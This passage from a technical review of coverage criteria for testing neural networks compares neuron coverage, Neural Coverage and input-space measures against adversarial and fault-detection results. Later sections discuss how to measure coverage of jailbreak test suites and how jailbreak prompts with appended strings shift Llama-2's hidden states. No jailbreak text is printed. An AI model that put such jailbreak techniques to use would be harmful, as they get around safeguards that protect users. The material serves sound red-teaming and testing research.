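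This comparison provides little evidence about test suites, because Dong and colleagues ran the same standard test set on every model trained for a given task. It is like running the same tests on 100 programs and checking whether the programs with higher coverage have fewer bugs. Testers usually need to know which of several suites will find more failures in one system.

Their second comparison is closer to that question. They added the adversarial examples to the test set, measured the increase in coverage, and checked whether larger increases went with larger gains in robustness after retraining. They did not find this pattern for any criterion, and the only significant correlation was negative, between top-k coverage and the CLEVER scores of models trained on CIFAR-10. Some of their other correlations varied with the type of network, and one family of models often gave results opposite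 to the rest.

### Coverage-guided search against gradient-based search

Yan and colleagues compared two ways of generating images that a model misclassifies. DeepHunter, a coverage-guided fuzzer, changes an image's brightness, contrast, blur or noise, or rotates, shifts, scales or shears it. It then uses coverage to decide which images to develop further. PGD follows the gradient of the model's loss and does not use coverage. The researchers generated 1,000 images with each method for each of eight models and counted the misclassifications.

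| Model | Images | DeepHunter | PGD |
|---|---|---|---|
| LeNet-1 | Handwritten digits | 92.5% | 100% |
| LeNet-4 | Handwritten digits | 90.0% | 100% |
| LeNet-5 | Handwritten digits | 84.3% | 100% |
| VGG-16 | Color photographs | 94.4% | 88.7% |
| ResNet-20 | Color photographs | 94.4% | 99.8% |
| SADL-1 | House numbers | 61.7% | 100% |
| SADL-2 | House numbers | 92.4% | 99.9% |
| SADL-3 | House numbers | 64.4% | 100% |

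PGD did better on every model except VGG-16. The largest change to any pixel was also on average 3 to 100 times greater in DeepHunter's images than in PGD's. The researchers acknowledge that this measure is imperfect, since rotating an image changes many pixels without changing what it shows.

The table does not isolate the effect of coverage. PGD uses the gradient to change an input directly toward a wrong answer, while DeepHunter makes random changes. A gradient-based attack would probably beat a random search whether or not coverage guided the search.

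Yan and colleagues also tested whether coverage is useful for choosing training data. They built ten training sets, adding 250 coverage-raising images each time, and retrained the model on each set. Coverage rose with every addition, but none of their robustness measures improved steadily.

Yang and colleagues repeated this work with more models, a second gradient-based attack and a fourth image collection, made up of satellite images. They again found no steady improvement and that the gradient-based attacks exposed more failures (p < 0.001). They also split DeepHunter into two versions, one limited to changes such as brightness and noise, the other to changes such as rotation and blurring. The two versions did not differ significantly in how many failures they found, so the choice of image changes does not seem to explain DeepHunter's lower success rate.

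Their most useful addition was a better-controlled test of coverage. They collected altered images that a model misclassified and split them by whether they raised coverage, so the two groups were meant to differ only in coverage. Models retrained on the coverage-raising images were not significantly better on any of eleven measures, with p-values between 0.079 and 0.487. These results do not rule out a small benefit. The experiment also tested only which failures are useful for retraining, so it does not show whether tests that raise coverage are more likely to find failures.

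### Test suites built to raise coverage

In *Is Neuron Coverage a Meaningful Measure for Testing Deep Neural Networks?*, Harel-Canada, Wang and colleagues (2020) came closer to isolating the effect of coverage by adding it as a goal to existing attacks. Four of their eight models classify handwritten digits, two classify color photographs and two choose a car's steering angle. For each suite, the researchers started with 100 images, spread evenly across the classes, and altered them with the CW or PGD attack.

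The extra goal is a regularizer, a term that pushes a search toward solutions with some desired property. For CW, the search minimizes

attack loss + size of the change + λ × unevenness of activations

The attack loss is low when the network gives the wrong answer. Unevenness measures how far a layer's activations are from being equal, so reducing it should make inactive neurons more active. The weight λ determines how much this goal counts. The researchers varied λ from 0 to 100,000, the attack settings and the targeted layers, which produced 2,095 suites and more than 200,000 images.

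On average across the models, the original images covered 22.8% of neurons at a threshold of 0.2, and the regularizer raised this by about a sixth. But at a threshold of 0.75, average coverage fell on both steering models.

Harel-Canada and colleagues then correlated coverage with three properties of the suites. The first was the attack success rate, which they treated as the rate of detected defects. The second was naturalness, or how realistic the images look according to two standard scores. The third was the balance of the network's answers, which is 1 if the answers are spread evenly over all classes and 0 if they are all the same. They calculated 64 correlations for each property and called those of at least 0.7 strong.

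| Property | Strong and positive | Negative |
|---|---|---|
| Attack success | 2 of 64 | 33 of 64 |
| Naturalness | 1 of 64 | 44 of 64 |
| Balance of answers | 3 of 64 | 21 of 64 |

The 64 correlations with attack success come from eight models, two attacks and four thresholds. The two strong positive correlations (0.76 and 0.75) both come from one digit classifier under the CW attack. Eight of the 64 have no value. Of the 33 negative correlations, 23 are weaker than −0.3 and only one is strong (−0.83).

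When the researchers averaged over the models for each attack and threshold, seven of the eight averages were between −0.08 and 0.10, and the other was −0.38, for CW at a threshold of 0. On a 56-layer photograph classifier, however, higher coverage went with more successful attacks at every threshold above 0. The relationship seems to vary from model to model and to be close to zero on average, so these results do not establish that coverage generally reduces the number of failures found.

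The results on naturalness are more consistent. One of the two scores, FID, measures how far a set of images is from the originals. None of its 32 correlations with coverage supported the idea that higher coverage makes images more natural. In one example, a suite with 29% coverage had an FID of 0.10, while a suite with 33% coverage had an FID of 2.96 and visibly noisier images. More than half of the naturalness correlations for PGD were not statistically significant, perhaps because PGD strictly limits how far an image can change.

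To study the balance of the network's answers, the researchers took 30 correctly classified images of each digit and altered them to increase coverage. Coverage rose by about 40%, but 45% of the network's answers were now "8". Images of an 8 activate more neurons than images of most other digits, so altering other digits until the network classifies them as 8 can raise coverage. *NCCR* (2025) found that images of the same class produce very similar activations, and that none of the 1,000 images it examined came close to activating every neuron. It concludes that blindly maximizing coverage is unreasonable because coverage naturally differs between classes.

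### How far the regularizer explains the result

Part of the negative relationship may be a product of the experiment's design. The regularizer and the attack loss belong to the same sum, so a larger λ makes the search care less about producing a wrong answer. Harel-Canada and colleagues report the average success rate for each weight:

| λ | Attack success rate |
|---|---|
| 0 | 65% |
| 1 | 53% |
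| 10 | 51% |
| 100 | 48% |
| 1,000 | 43% |
| 10,000 | 38% |
| 100,000 | 35% |

Any additional goal, even making the images bluer, could have a similar effect. A fairer experiment would include a second regularizer unrelated to coverage and compare suites with equal weights. If attack success fell just as far, the decline would not count against coverage in particular. About 23% of the suites still had a 100% success rate, so the conflict is not absolute.

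The researchers also examined suites from DeepXplore and DeepTest, another coverage-guided tool, neither of which uses their regularizer. They found no strong positive correlation between coverage and failures in either, which makes it less likely that the regularizer alone explains the lack of correlation. However, many of the driving scenes in these suites had turned completely white, so no one could tell what the right steering angle was.

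Harel-Canada and colleagues say they found a lack of correlation, not causation, and write, "we do not claim that NC is useless." In their abstract, they go further and state that higher coverage leads to fewer detected defects. The cautious wording fits the data better. Their experiment is evidence against maximizing neuron coverage when generating tests, but it does not rule out other uses, such as checking whether a suite leaves a large part of a network inactive.

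### Why a neuron differs from a line of code

A fault in ordinary code is usually in particular lines. In the restaurant function, the program can crash only when line 7 runs, so a suite that never runs line 7 cannot expose the bug. So even a weak criterion such as statement coverage can reveal a real gap in a test suite.

A network's wrong answers come from many weights acting together, so no single part is equivalent to line 7. A neuron below the threshold still influences the result unless its activation is zero. At a threshold of 0.75, a neuron with an activation of 0.7 counts as uncovered even though it may contribute nearly as much as a covered one.

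A simple calculation helps explain how an attack can succeed with little or no new coverage. Suppose 1,000 neurons contribute to the score for "car", each with a weight of 0.5 or −0.5. An attacker changes an image so that each neuron's activation moves by 0.01 in the direction that lowers the score. The score falls by 1,000 × 0.5 × 0.01 = 5 points, which may be enough for another class to win. But only neurons that were already within 0.01 of the coverage threshold can cross it.

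Yan and colleagues make the related point that a program does something new when it executes a new statement, whereas a network's behavior changes continuously, so nothing special need happen when an activation passes the 0.75 threshold. What the network has computed may depend on the whole pattern of activations, not on which neurons are above the threshold.

Single neurons are also hard to interpret. Pei and colleagues assumed that each neuron tends to extract its own feature, although they noted exceptions. Harel-Canada and colleagues answer that neurons in a layer work together and that many respond to a mixture of unrelated things. For example, one neuron responds to cats, foxes and cars. A picture of a cat covers this neuron without testing how the network handles cars.

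Even if every neuron detected exactly one thing, counting them separately would leave most combinations untested. Harel-Canada and colleagues imagine a driving network with one neuron for vehicles and one for stop signs. A single image with both gives 100% coverage, so a suite can reach full coverage without including a stop sign on an empty road. A set of n neurons that are either on or off has up to 2ⁿ activation patterns. The six neurons in the earlier example have up to 64, and one image that activated all six would give full coverage after testing a single pattern.

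Repairs also differ. A programmer who fixes line 7 leaves the other lines as they were, so most earlier test results still apply. Developers usually repair a network by retraining it, which can change all of its weights. Dong and colleagues suggest that the retrained network may effectively be a new model. Its neurons may respond to different inputs, so the tests that covered the old network may not cover the new one.

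## Neural Coverage (NLC) and its 2026 review

Neuron coverage measures each neuron separately and records only whether its activation passed a threshold. Yuan, Pang and Wang tried to fix both problems in *Revisiting Neuron Coverage for DNN Testing* (2023) with Neural Coverage (NLC), which scores a test suite by how widely the activations in each layer vary and how they vary together. Kim and colleagues published a critical review of NLC in 2026 at ICSE, the software-engineering conference where NLC first appeared. They argue that NLC is not a reliable coverage criterion and dispute part of the evidence for it.

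### Eight requirements

Yuan and colleagues began with a list of what a coverage criterion for neural networks should do:

1. Describe each neuron's output as a continuous number.
2. Take account of correlations between neurons, since the neurons in a layer work together.
3. Describe how a layer's outputs are distributed.
4. Reflect density, meaning which outputs are common and which are rare.
5. Make use of what the training data show about the network's activations.
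6. Use matrix operations, which graphics processors do quickly.
7. Allow testers to add an input without recalculating everything.
8. Have no settings for the tester to choose.

Neuron coverage fails the last requirement because someone has to choose the threshold, and that choice can change the score from nearly 100% to about 20%. Kim and colleagues accept that only NLC meets all eight requirements. However, the list does not require that adding a test never lowers coverage, that the order of the tests makes no difference, or that coverage has a maximum.

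### From variance to a score

For a single neuron, NLC is the variance of its activation, which is the average squared distance from the mean. For two neurons, it also uses their covariance, the average product of their distances from their means. Covariance is positive if the two activations tend to rise together and negative if one tends to rise as the other falls. A layer of m neurons has an m × m matrix of these numbers, with the variances on the diagonal. The layer's score is the average absolute value of the entries:

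NLC(layer) = (1/m²) · Σᵢ Σⱼ |cov(i, j)|

The network's score is the sum over its layers.

DeepXplore describes an imaginary classifier of cars and faces with one neuron for "nose" and one for "red". Suppose each activation is either 0 or 1, and a clown's face sets both to 1.

| Suite | Variance of each neuron | Covariance | NLC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary face, red car | 0.250 | −0.250 | 0.250 |
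| Ordinary face, red car, clown | 0.222 | −0.111 | 0.167 |
| Ordinary face, red car, clown, blue car | 0.250 | 0 | 0.125 |

NLC distinguishes these suites, while neuron coverage gives all three 100%. But the suite with all four combinations scores half as much as the suite with two. In the smallest suite the neurons always move in opposite directions, and a strong correlation of either sign raises NLC. Adding the clown, which the network might mistake for a car, lowers the score. The example shows that the formula allows this, but real layers have many more neurons, so it doesn't show how often this happens.

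### The evidence for NLC

Scores from different criteria are on different scales, so an NLC of 0.7 cannot be meaningfully compared with a neuron coverage of 0.5. Yuan and colleagues instead decided in advance which suites should score higher, then checked which criteria ranked them in that order.

The first comparison concerned diversity and used three test suites. One was an ordinary test set of 10,000 images. The other two contained copies of 100 of those images with random noise added, 10,000 copies in one suite and 100,000 in the other. The ordinary test set was supposed to score highest and the suite of 10,000 copies lowest.

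The second comparison concerned failures. Yuan and colleagues expected adversarial examples from the PGD and CW attacks to score higher than the ordinary test set, and on many older criteria they did. They then altered 1,000 test images with the same attacks but kept the alterations too weak to change the network's answers. They expected this suite to score lower than the ordinary test set, which was ten times larger, but it did so only on NLC. They concluded that the other criteria were responding to the unusual look of adversarial changes, not to failures.

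They also used NLC to guide a search that alters inputs, and reported that NLC exposed better and more varied errors than the other criteria did. Kim and colleagues consider this experiment properly designed but object to the two comparisons of suites.

### More tests, lower score

Suppose two tests give a neuron activations of +10 and −10. The mean is 0, so the variance is (100 + 100)/2 = 100. Adding two tests with activations of +5 and −5 lowers the variance to (100 + 100 + 25 + 25)/4 = 62.5. Kim and colleagues point out that the larger suite is no less effective than the smaller one, and may be more effective if the new inputs are interesting boundary cases.

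Yuan and colleagues had partly anticipated this problem. They update the score only when a test raises it and ignore the test otherwise. The score never falls, but it depends on the order of the tests. If +10 and −10 come first, the score is 100 and the other two tests have no effect. If +5 and −5 come first, the score is 25 after two tests and 62.5 after all four.

To see how much this matters, the reviewers ran the same test images through three networks in 20 random orders. The images came from CIFAR-10 and ImageNet, a more complex collection of photographs. The table shows the gap between the highest and lowest scores as a share of the highest.

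| Network | CIFAR-10 | ImageNet |
|---|---|---|
| ResNet50 | 1.58% | 7.46% |
| VGG16 | 4.22% | 10.42% |
| MobileNetV2 | 0.84% | 8.74% |

These are the extremes of 20 runs. On CIFAR-10, the standard deviation was about 1% of the score or less. Testers can also fix the order, and the unshuffled images gave the same score every time. But on ImageNet, a gap of a few percent between two suites may reflect only the order of the images.

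NLC also has no maximum, and its size depends partly on the scale of the activations. In a ReLU network, doubling all the activations in one layer and halving the next layer's weights leaves the network's outputs unchanged but makes the first layer's NLC four times as high. A score therefore cannot show what share of the testing is complete. Yuan and colleagues wrote in their original paper that network coverage is not directly comparable to program coverage, and that developers should simply try to maximize NLC. Kim and colleagues answer that this gives no guidance on when to stop. Yuan and colleagues do not appear to have published a reply to the review.

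Two of the reviewers, Kim and Yoo, had faced the same difficulty with surprise adequacy, their own unbounded measure of how far an input's activations differ from those in training. They turned it into a criterion, surprise coverage, by setting a lower and an upper bound, dividing the range into buckets and counting the buckets that the tests reach. The same method would give NLC a maximum and make it independent of order. But the tester would have to choose the buckets, which conflicts with the requirements for continuous outputs and no settings.

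The reviewers think a continuous measure based on volume might avoid part of this conflict. For one neuron, such a measure could be the distance between the lowest and highest activations. The tests at +10 and −10 give a distance of 20, and adding the tests at +5 and −5 doesn't change it, regardless of the order in which the tests are run. This measure still has no maximum.

### What the sum hides

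Yuan and colleagues wanted NLC to reflect the structure of a layer's activations, but adding up the entries of the covariance matrix discards much of that structure. Kim and colleagues give an example with three neurons, each with a variance of 4. In one version, neurons 1 and 2 have a covariance of 1, as do neurons 2 and 3, and neurons 1 and 3 are uncorrelated. In the other, neurons 1 and 3 have a covariance of 2, and neuron 2 is uncorrelated with both. The entries add up to 16 in both cases, so NLC is the same. The sum also gives covariances extra weight because each one appears twice in the matrix.

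The reviewers suggest using the determinant of the matrix, which measures the volume over which the activations spread. The determinant is 56 in the first version and 48 in the second. It also puts the three suites of cars and faces in a more sensible order, rising from 0 to 0.037 and then 0.0625. But the reviewers acknowledge that it does not solve the main problem. For a single neuron the determinant is the variance, so it still falls from 100 to 62.5. It is also zero whenever a suite has no more tests than the layer has neurons, so small suites would all score zero on a large layer.

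Adding the layers together also distorts NLC. In all six combinations of network and image dataset, the last layer supplied more than 89% of the total. For ResNet50 on ImageNet it supplied 90.85%, one other layer supplied 6.8%, and the remaining 52 layers together about 2.3%. The last layer of these networks produces the class scores, so NLC mostly measures how much those scores vary from test to test. Kim and colleagues note that this could be defended on the grounds that deeper layers represent more meaningful features and that earlier studies often measured only the deepest one. But Yuan and colleagues intended NLC to include information from every layer.

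### Which suite should score higher

The disagreement about the evidence starts with whether the ordinary test set must be more diverse than the noisy copies of 100 pictures. Kim and colleagues say it need not be, because the network may respond differently to each copy, even though a person sees the same pictures repeated many times.

To support this, they sorted the CIFAR-10 test images into 100 clusters by the activations they produce and made noisy copies of one image from each cluster. They compared the copies' average activation pattern with that of the full test set, using a distance that is zero when two distributions are identical. The distance was about 0.00008 for these copies and 0.011 for copies of 100 images from a single cluster. Copies of randomly chosen images were also very close to the full set.

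This shows that 100 images can reproduce the average behavior of 10,000. It does not show that they are as diverse, because two suites with the same average can differ greatly in how much their inputs vary. The reviewers also checked variety more directly by using another method to group the test images into 40 clusters. Forty images, one per cluster, were enough to cover all the clusters, so the other 9,960 added no coverage by this measure.

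A more basic objection to the comparison based on failures is that adversarial examples, though good at exposing failures, may all come from a small part of the input space. Kim and colleagues compare them to a single test that crashes a program, which usually covers less code than a full suite of passing tests. A criterion that gives the adversarial suite a lower score is therefore not necessarily wrong. Similarly, eight jailbreak prompts from the *FuzzLLM* template to which GPT-4 was most vulnerable would almost certainly have found a failure, but they would cover only one of the seven templates.

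The reviewers also tested the claim that weakly altered images make a poor suite. Using DeepCrime, a tool that three of them had helped build, they made 101 mutants of a CIFAR-10 network, or versions with artificial faults that imitate developers' mistakes. A suite "kills" a mutant if its results distinguish the mutant from the original network. The ordinary test set killed 44 mutants and the altered images killed 46. The reviewers attribute this to the alterations pushing images closer to the boundaries between classes, where a faulty network is more likely to give a different answer.

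A difference of two mutants on one image collection is too small to show that altered images are better. The reviewers also seem to have altered the whole test set, whereas Yuan and colleagues altered only 1,000 images, so the experiment removes the difference in size that was part of the original argument. Still, the result is a reason to doubt that a criterion must be faulty if it scores the altered images higher.

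### Testing a criterion against faults

Kim and colleagues recommend comparing suites only when one contains the other. If a tester builds a sequence of suites by adding tests, each suite is at least as strong as the one before, so the correct order is known. Researchers can measure how strongly a criterion responds to each addition. This works only for criteria whose scores never fall when tests are added, which excludes NLC in its basic form. Suite size could also explain much of the link between coverage and faults, as it could in the Java programs Inozemtseva and Holmes studied. A fair test would compare additions of the same size that raise coverage by different amounts.

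The reviewers also advise reporting coverage for each layer separately and judging criteria by a wide range of faults, not just adversarial examples. Separate scores would show which layers a suite neglects, but they may not show which of two suites is better, because each can score higher on a different layer. No comprehensive collection of real neural network faults exists, so researchers often have to use mutants.

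Some researchers measure a test suite's adequacy directly by its mutation score, the share of mutants it kills. *DeepMetis* (2021) generates inputs to raise that score. It cites an earlier comparison by Jahangirova and Tonella, two of the reviewers, in which mutation score separated weak test sets from strong ones better than neuron coverage or surprise coverage did. Mutation scoring takes a lot of compute because it requires training many faulty networks, so *Latent Space Class Dispersion* (2025) proposes a measure that needs less. This measure correlated with mutation scores for 15 kinds of fault more strongly than a version of surprise coverage did.

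*Black-Box Testing of Deep Neural Networks Through Test Case Diversity* (2021) examined seven older coverage criteria on six combinations of network and data, with five suite sizes for each, and concluded that coverage is not a good indicator of fault detection. The study did not test NLC. The evidence linking NLC to fault detection comes largely from the disputed comparisons and the search experiment.

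Kim and colleagues accept that NLC could still guide automatic test generation, and that it may help researchers compare suites even though it tends to fall. Its value for either use depends on whether it finds more failures than the alternatives for the same effort. In *FuzzInsight*, Vekariya, Faghih and Pretschner (2026) ran fuzzers guided by seven criteria, including neuron coverage and surprise coverage, on four image collections and retrained the networks on the failures. Accuracy on new altered images rose by about 78 percentage points on average, with only modest differences between criteria, but the average running time ranged from about two hours for the fastest criterion to more than 52 hours for k-multisection coverage. If NLC behaves like these criteria, its speed may matter more than its eight requirements.

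*Rethinking Diversity in Deep Neural Network Testing* (Wang, Wang et al., 2023) goes further and argues that testers should search directly for misclassified inputs instead of aiming for diverse suites. The strong results of gradient-based attacks support this for image classifiers when the goal is to find as many failures as possible. NLC could still help testers choose a varied set from the failures they find this way. Researchers have also calculated NLC for jailbreak prompts.

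## Input-space coverage for image classifiers

Template coverage describes the prompts in a suite, not what happens inside the model. Researchers have tested a similar idea on image classifiers by measuring which combinations of visual features a suite contains. These measures don't require access to the network, and retraining the network doesn't change them. Some have correlated with errors more strongly than neuron coverage has, although the highest published correlation is weak evidence about coverage.

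### From pixels to a few features

A black-and-white image of 64 by 64 pixels has 4,096 values, far too many to divide the input space into cells directly. But most pixel patterns look like static, and real images vary in many fewer ways. In dSprites, an artificial collection of white shapes on black backgrounds, five features determine every image: shape, size, rotation, and horizontal and vertical position.

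Nobody can write such a list for photographs, so Dola, Dwyer and Soffa (2023), in *Input Distribution Coverage*, learn the features from the training images. They use a variational autoencoder (VAE), which consists of two neural networks. The encoder compresses each image into a few numbers, called latent features, and the decoder tries to rebuild the image from them. Training also pushes each latent feature toward a standard bell curve. The researchers then calculate coverage as follows:

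1. Reject test images that look too different from the training images.
2. Encode the rest, and ignore latent features that hardly vary from image to image.
3. Cut the range of each remaining feature into intervals that are equally likely under the bell curve.
4. Count the combinations of t intervals, each from a different feature, that appear in at least one image.
5. Divide by the number of combinations that a realistic image could have.

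The last step leaves out very improbable combinations, such as extreme values on many features at once. The tester decides how much of the distribution to include, for example 99.99%.

In one example, a suite has four dSprites images, and the VAE has five useful features with four intervals each. The filter rejects one image because it is completely black. For t = 1 there are 5 × 4 = 20 intervals, and the other three images cover 11 of them, so coverage is 55%. The decoder can generate images for the nine missing intervals, and two new images are enough to reach 100%. For t = 2 there are 160 pairs of intervals. Each image covers ten, so the three original and two new images cover at most 50 pairs, or 31%.

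Neuron coverage does not exclude unrealistic images. *Distribution-Aware Testing of Neural Networks Using Generative Models* (2021) points out that an invalid input to an ordinary program runs only the code that checks inputs and handles errors. A neural network has no separate part for handling invalid images, so they can raise coverage anywhere in the network. A test suite with higher coverage is therefore not necessarily better.

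Filters differ in which images they accept as realistic, though. When Dola and colleagues gave three filters the same 2,000 generated images, the filters accepted between 1,628 and 1,845. The filter the researchers used in their main experiments took more than 99% of the computing time.

### A correlation of 0.99

Dola and colleagues compared coverage with errors on twelve networks: three each for handwritten digits, clothing, small color photographs and ImageNet. They counted a fault whenever a network misclassified an image from the ordinary test set, so the faults were natural errors, not adversarial examples. They set t to 3 and used 20 intervals per feature.

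For each latent feature, they built a sequence of 20 suites. The first suite contained all test images in the feature's first interval, and each later suite added the images in the next interval. Within these sequences, the rank correlation between coverage and the number of misclassified images was between 0.99 and 1.

The correlation was almost certain to be high because each suite contains the one before it, so neither coverage nor the number of errors found can fall as the suites grow. The number of images would have correlated with errors about as well. The experiment shows that errors occurred across the whole range of each feature, but not that the higher-coverage suite finds more errors when two suites are the same size.

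Another of their experiments did separate the effect of variety from that of size. Starting from a set of dSprites images, the researchers added either images with a new feature value, such as a new shape, or about nine times as many images without a new value. The new values raised coverage more in 585 of 750 comparisons. Rotation was the exception, probably because a square turned by 90 degrees looks the same.

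The researchers compared their measure, input distribution coverage, with neuron coverage only on how much each rose when they added generated images to the full test set. Input distribution coverage always rose more, and it rose by at least 1% in 20 of 25 cases. It is therefore more sensitive to new tests, but the comparison did not involve faults.

Abbasishahkoo, Dadkhah and colleagues (2023), in *TEASMA*, separately tested how input distribution coverage relates to the share of faults a suite detects, using seven networks and six image collections. The relationship was strong, but its shape varied widely between networks and was usually far from linear. A coverage score of 50% may therefore correspond to different shares of faults detected in two networks. To account for this, they used each network's training data to learn how to predict fault detection from coverage. These predictions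 had a typical error of 0.18 on a scale from 0 to 1, compared with 0.09 for predictions based on mutation scores.

The score also depends on the VAE. Dola and colleagues trained four VAEs for the clothing images, and the number of useful features ranged from 4 to 15. With 20 intervals per feature, 4 features give 32,000 three-way combinations and 15 give 3.64 million, before removing the improbable ones.

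Coverage can still reveal gaps that other measures miss. A suite of only left-leaning digits had the same mutation score as the full test set, since both detected 100% of the artificial faults in a digit classifier. Input distribution coverage was 36% for the left-leaning suite and 59% for the full set. Some of that difference must come from the smaller number of images, but the mutation score did not reveal that all the right-leaning digits were missing.

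### The Minnesota criterion

Researchers at the University of Minnesota had proposed a related measure in *Manifold for Machine Learning Assurance* (2020). Byun, Rayadurgam and Heimdahl, in *Black-Box Testing of Deep Neural Networks*, later defined it precisely and tested it. Their manifold combination coverage also uses a VAE, but it counts combinations of all the latent features at once. With d features and k intervals each,

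coverage = (cells that contain a test) / kᵈ

In an example with two features, each divided into ten intervals, 45 images of handwritten digits covered 34 of the 100 cells. The researchers had deliberately left out the digits 2 and 6, and some of the empty cells produced those digits when decoded. Testers can't work out which inputs to add in this way from a neuron that no test has activated.

The number of cells grows exponentially with the number of features. The experiments used seven features with five or six intervals each, which makes 78,125 or 279,936 cells, so a suite of 10,000 images can cover at most about 13% or 4% of them. Dola and colleagues calculate that combining all the features would need about 10⁸¹ cells for some of their image collections, so they count combinations of only three features. They also object that the Minnesota criterion counts unrealistic images and cells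 that no realistic image could reach.

Byun and colleagues did control the size of their suites. They trained three kinds of network on each of three tasks: classifying digits, classifying small color photographs and steering a car. For each coverage criterion, they went through a large pool of images in the same random order and kept only images that raised coverage, up to a fixed number. The pools included images with noise or other ordinary corruptions but no adversarial examples. They counted any answer that differed from the correct one as a failure. This definition is clear for a classifier, but it doesn't specify how large a steering error has to be to count.

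The table shows the share of tests that revealed a failure in ResNet-32 networks. The manifold criterion used six intervals, and neuron coverage used a threshold of 1.5. Prioritization picks the images with the least certain predictions and does not use coverage.

| Selection method | Digits | Photographs | Steering |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random | 11.0% | 11.2% | 17.1% |
| Manifold combination coverage | 7.6% | 11.6% | 40.0% |
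| Surprise coverage | 26.6% | 17.8% | not tested |
| Neuron coverage | 1.9% | 1.9% | 10.0% |
| Prioritization | 40.9% | 43.3% | 55.7% |

Manifold coverage was worse than random selection on digits, about equal on photographs and much better on steering. The steering pool came from different driving conditions than the training data, and Byun and colleagues suggest that criteria rewarding novelty do well in such cases. The other two kinds of network showed the same advantage on steering.

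The figures for neuron coverage are probably too low for a fair comparison. The suites built with it stopped growing early because few images activated a new neuron, and on the steering task the first images added revealed failures at a high rate.

Prioritization found the most failures on all three tasks, and combining it with any coverage criterion reduced that number. But coverage helped keep the suites representative. On a scale where 1 means a suite has the same mix of correct answers as the training data, the ResNet-32 steering suite scored 0.77 with manifold coverage, 0.69 with prioritization and 0.64 with random selection. A tester needs a representative suite to estimate how often a network fails, but not to find failures.

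### Diversity at a fixed suite size

*Black-Box Testing of Deep Neural Networks Through Test Case Diversity* compared neuron coverage and six other criteria with a measure called geometric diversity. An existing image network, VGG-16, first turns each image into a list of features. If V is the table of these features, with one row per image, the diversity of a suite S is

G(S) = det(V · Vᵀ)

G is the squared volume of the shape that the rows span. With two features, images at (1, 0) and (0, 1) span a square, and G is 1. Moving the second image to (0.9, 0.1), close to the first, lowers G to 0.01.

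Geometric diversity is not a coverage criterion, because it has no fixed maximum and falls to zero when a tester adds an exact copy of an image.

The researchers also changed what counts as a fault. A network may misclassify many similar images for the same reason, so they grouped the misclassified images by their features and by the correct and predicted labels. They counted each group as one fault, which gave 85 to 187 faults per network. To check the groups, they retrained two networks on 85% of the images in one group at a time. The retrained networks classified 67% and 69% of that group's remaining images correctly, on average, but only 28% and 30% of the images in other groups. The groups therefore seem to reflect partly separate problems.

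For each of six combinations of network and image collection, the researchers drew 60 random suites of natural images at each of five sizes, from 100 to 1,000 images. They correlated each measure with the number of faults found, comparing only suites of the same size.

Geometric diversity correlated positively and significantly with faults in all 30 settings. Neuron coverage did so in 2, and no other coverage criterion did so in more than 5. Across the seven coverage criteria, 18 of 210 correlations were positive and significant, compared with about five expected by chance alone.

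The correlations for geometric diversity were consistent but modest, ranging from 0.25 to 0.39 on the digit and clothing networks and on one of the two photograph networks. The same VGG-16 features help define both diversity and faults, so suites that are spread out in those features might reach more groups of misclassified images for that reason alone. To check for a related problem, the researchers grouped all the test images, not just the misclassified ones. Suites that reached more of these general groups did not find more faults, which makes that explanation less likely but does not rule it out.

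In preliminary tests, neither diversity nor coverage correlated with the number of misclassified images, but diverse suites did find more kinds of error. By analogy, a more diverse jailbreak suite might find more kinds of failure without a higher attack success rate.

### What prompts would need

None of these experiments used text, though both Dola and colleagues and *Black-Box Testing of Deep Neural Networks Through Test Case Diversity* suggest extending the work to it. As an easy first step, a tester could use an embedding model to turn each text into a list of numbers, with similar texts close together, then reduce that list to a few features and divide each feature into intervals. Unlike template coverage, this measure could distinguish two wordings of the same template, and near-copies would add little to the coverage score.

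If a tester uses seven features with five intervals each, as in the Minnesota experiments, there are 78,125 cells, and SORRY-Bench's 440 base prompts could reach at most 0.6% of them. Pairwise coverage is more realistic. The 21 pairs of features have 25 interval combinations each, or 525 in all. Each prompt covers 21 of these combinations, one per pair, so full pairwise coverage takes at least 25 prompts.

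The image methods also need a model of valid inputs, and validity is harder to define for prompts. A picture of a shoe is not a valid input for a digit classifier, but a chat model has to respond to whatever its users type. A filter trained on ordinary conversations might reject prompts that attackers write in ciphers or with invisible characters, but without a filter, meaningless strings would raise coverage.

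Testers would also have to agree on a distribution, because it determines where the intervals lie. If they use ordinary conversations, most jailbreaks may fall into a few unusual intervals, and coverage will barely distinguish one jailbreak suite from another. If they use published jailbreaks, the features will describe attacks that people already know. An encoder gives every input a position, even one unlike anything in its training data. A new kind of attack could therefore land in a cell that the suite already covers, and testers could not tell from the score that the suite lacked it.

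Even with an agreed distribution, prompts that are close together in the embedding may get different answers. An embedding that mainly reflects a prompt's subject could put a plain request from *Adversarial Humanities Benchmark* in the same cell as its literary rewrite, although the rewrites succeeded far more often.

Researchers could test an embedding measure the way the diversity study tested images. They would draw many jailbreak suites of the same size, group the violating answers into distinct kinds of failure, and check whether suites with higher coverage find more kinds. They should group the failures without using the embedding that defines coverage, so that the two measures don't agree merely because they share features.

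## Neuron coverage measured on jailbreak prompts

A tester who can see a language model's activations can use them to describe prompts and doesn't need a separate embedding. *Understanding the Effectiveness of Coverage Criteria for Large Language Models* (Zhou, Li and colleagues, 2024) measured neuron coverage and four related criteria on jailbreak prompts. Jailbreaks raised coverage more than paraphrases of ordinary questions did. This could mean that coverage responds to harmful behavior, or only that jailbreaks look different from the other prompts in the suite.

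### Hidden states, attention layers and MLP layers

Most current language models are transformers. Software first splits the prompt into tokens, which are words or parts of words, and the model represents each token as a list of numbers called its hidden state. A series of blocks then updates these hidden states. Llama-2-7B has 32 blocks, and each block has two layers. The attention layer brings information from earlier tokens into a token's hidden state. The MLP layer (short for multilayer perceptron) then processes each token's hidden state separately. If h is the hidden state at the start of a block, the block computes

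h′ = h + attention(h)

new h = h′ + MLP(h′)

Zhou and colleagues measured coverage at the last token of the prompt, which they call the last query token, just before the model begins to answer. They counted the outputs of the attention and MLP layers as neurons. Each token can draw only on the tokens before it, so the last token is the only one that can reflect the whole prompt. After the last block, the model converts that token's hidden state into a probability for every possible next token.

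The first experiment tested whether the hidden states of Llama-2-7B-Chat differ between kinds of prompts. It used 200 ordinary questions, 200 paraphrases of them, 200 harmful requests that models normally refuse, and 200 jailbreaks. Each jailbreak was a harmful request followed by a computer-generated string of characters. A clustering program grouped the prompts by their hidden states. In block 4, refused requests and jailbreaks were in the same cluster, but by block 31 they had separated. Ordinary questions and their paraphrases stayed together throughout. The hidden states therefore contain enough information to separate these kinds of prompts, but the added string could explain the separation just as well as the model's behavior could.

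### Why only five criteria were practical

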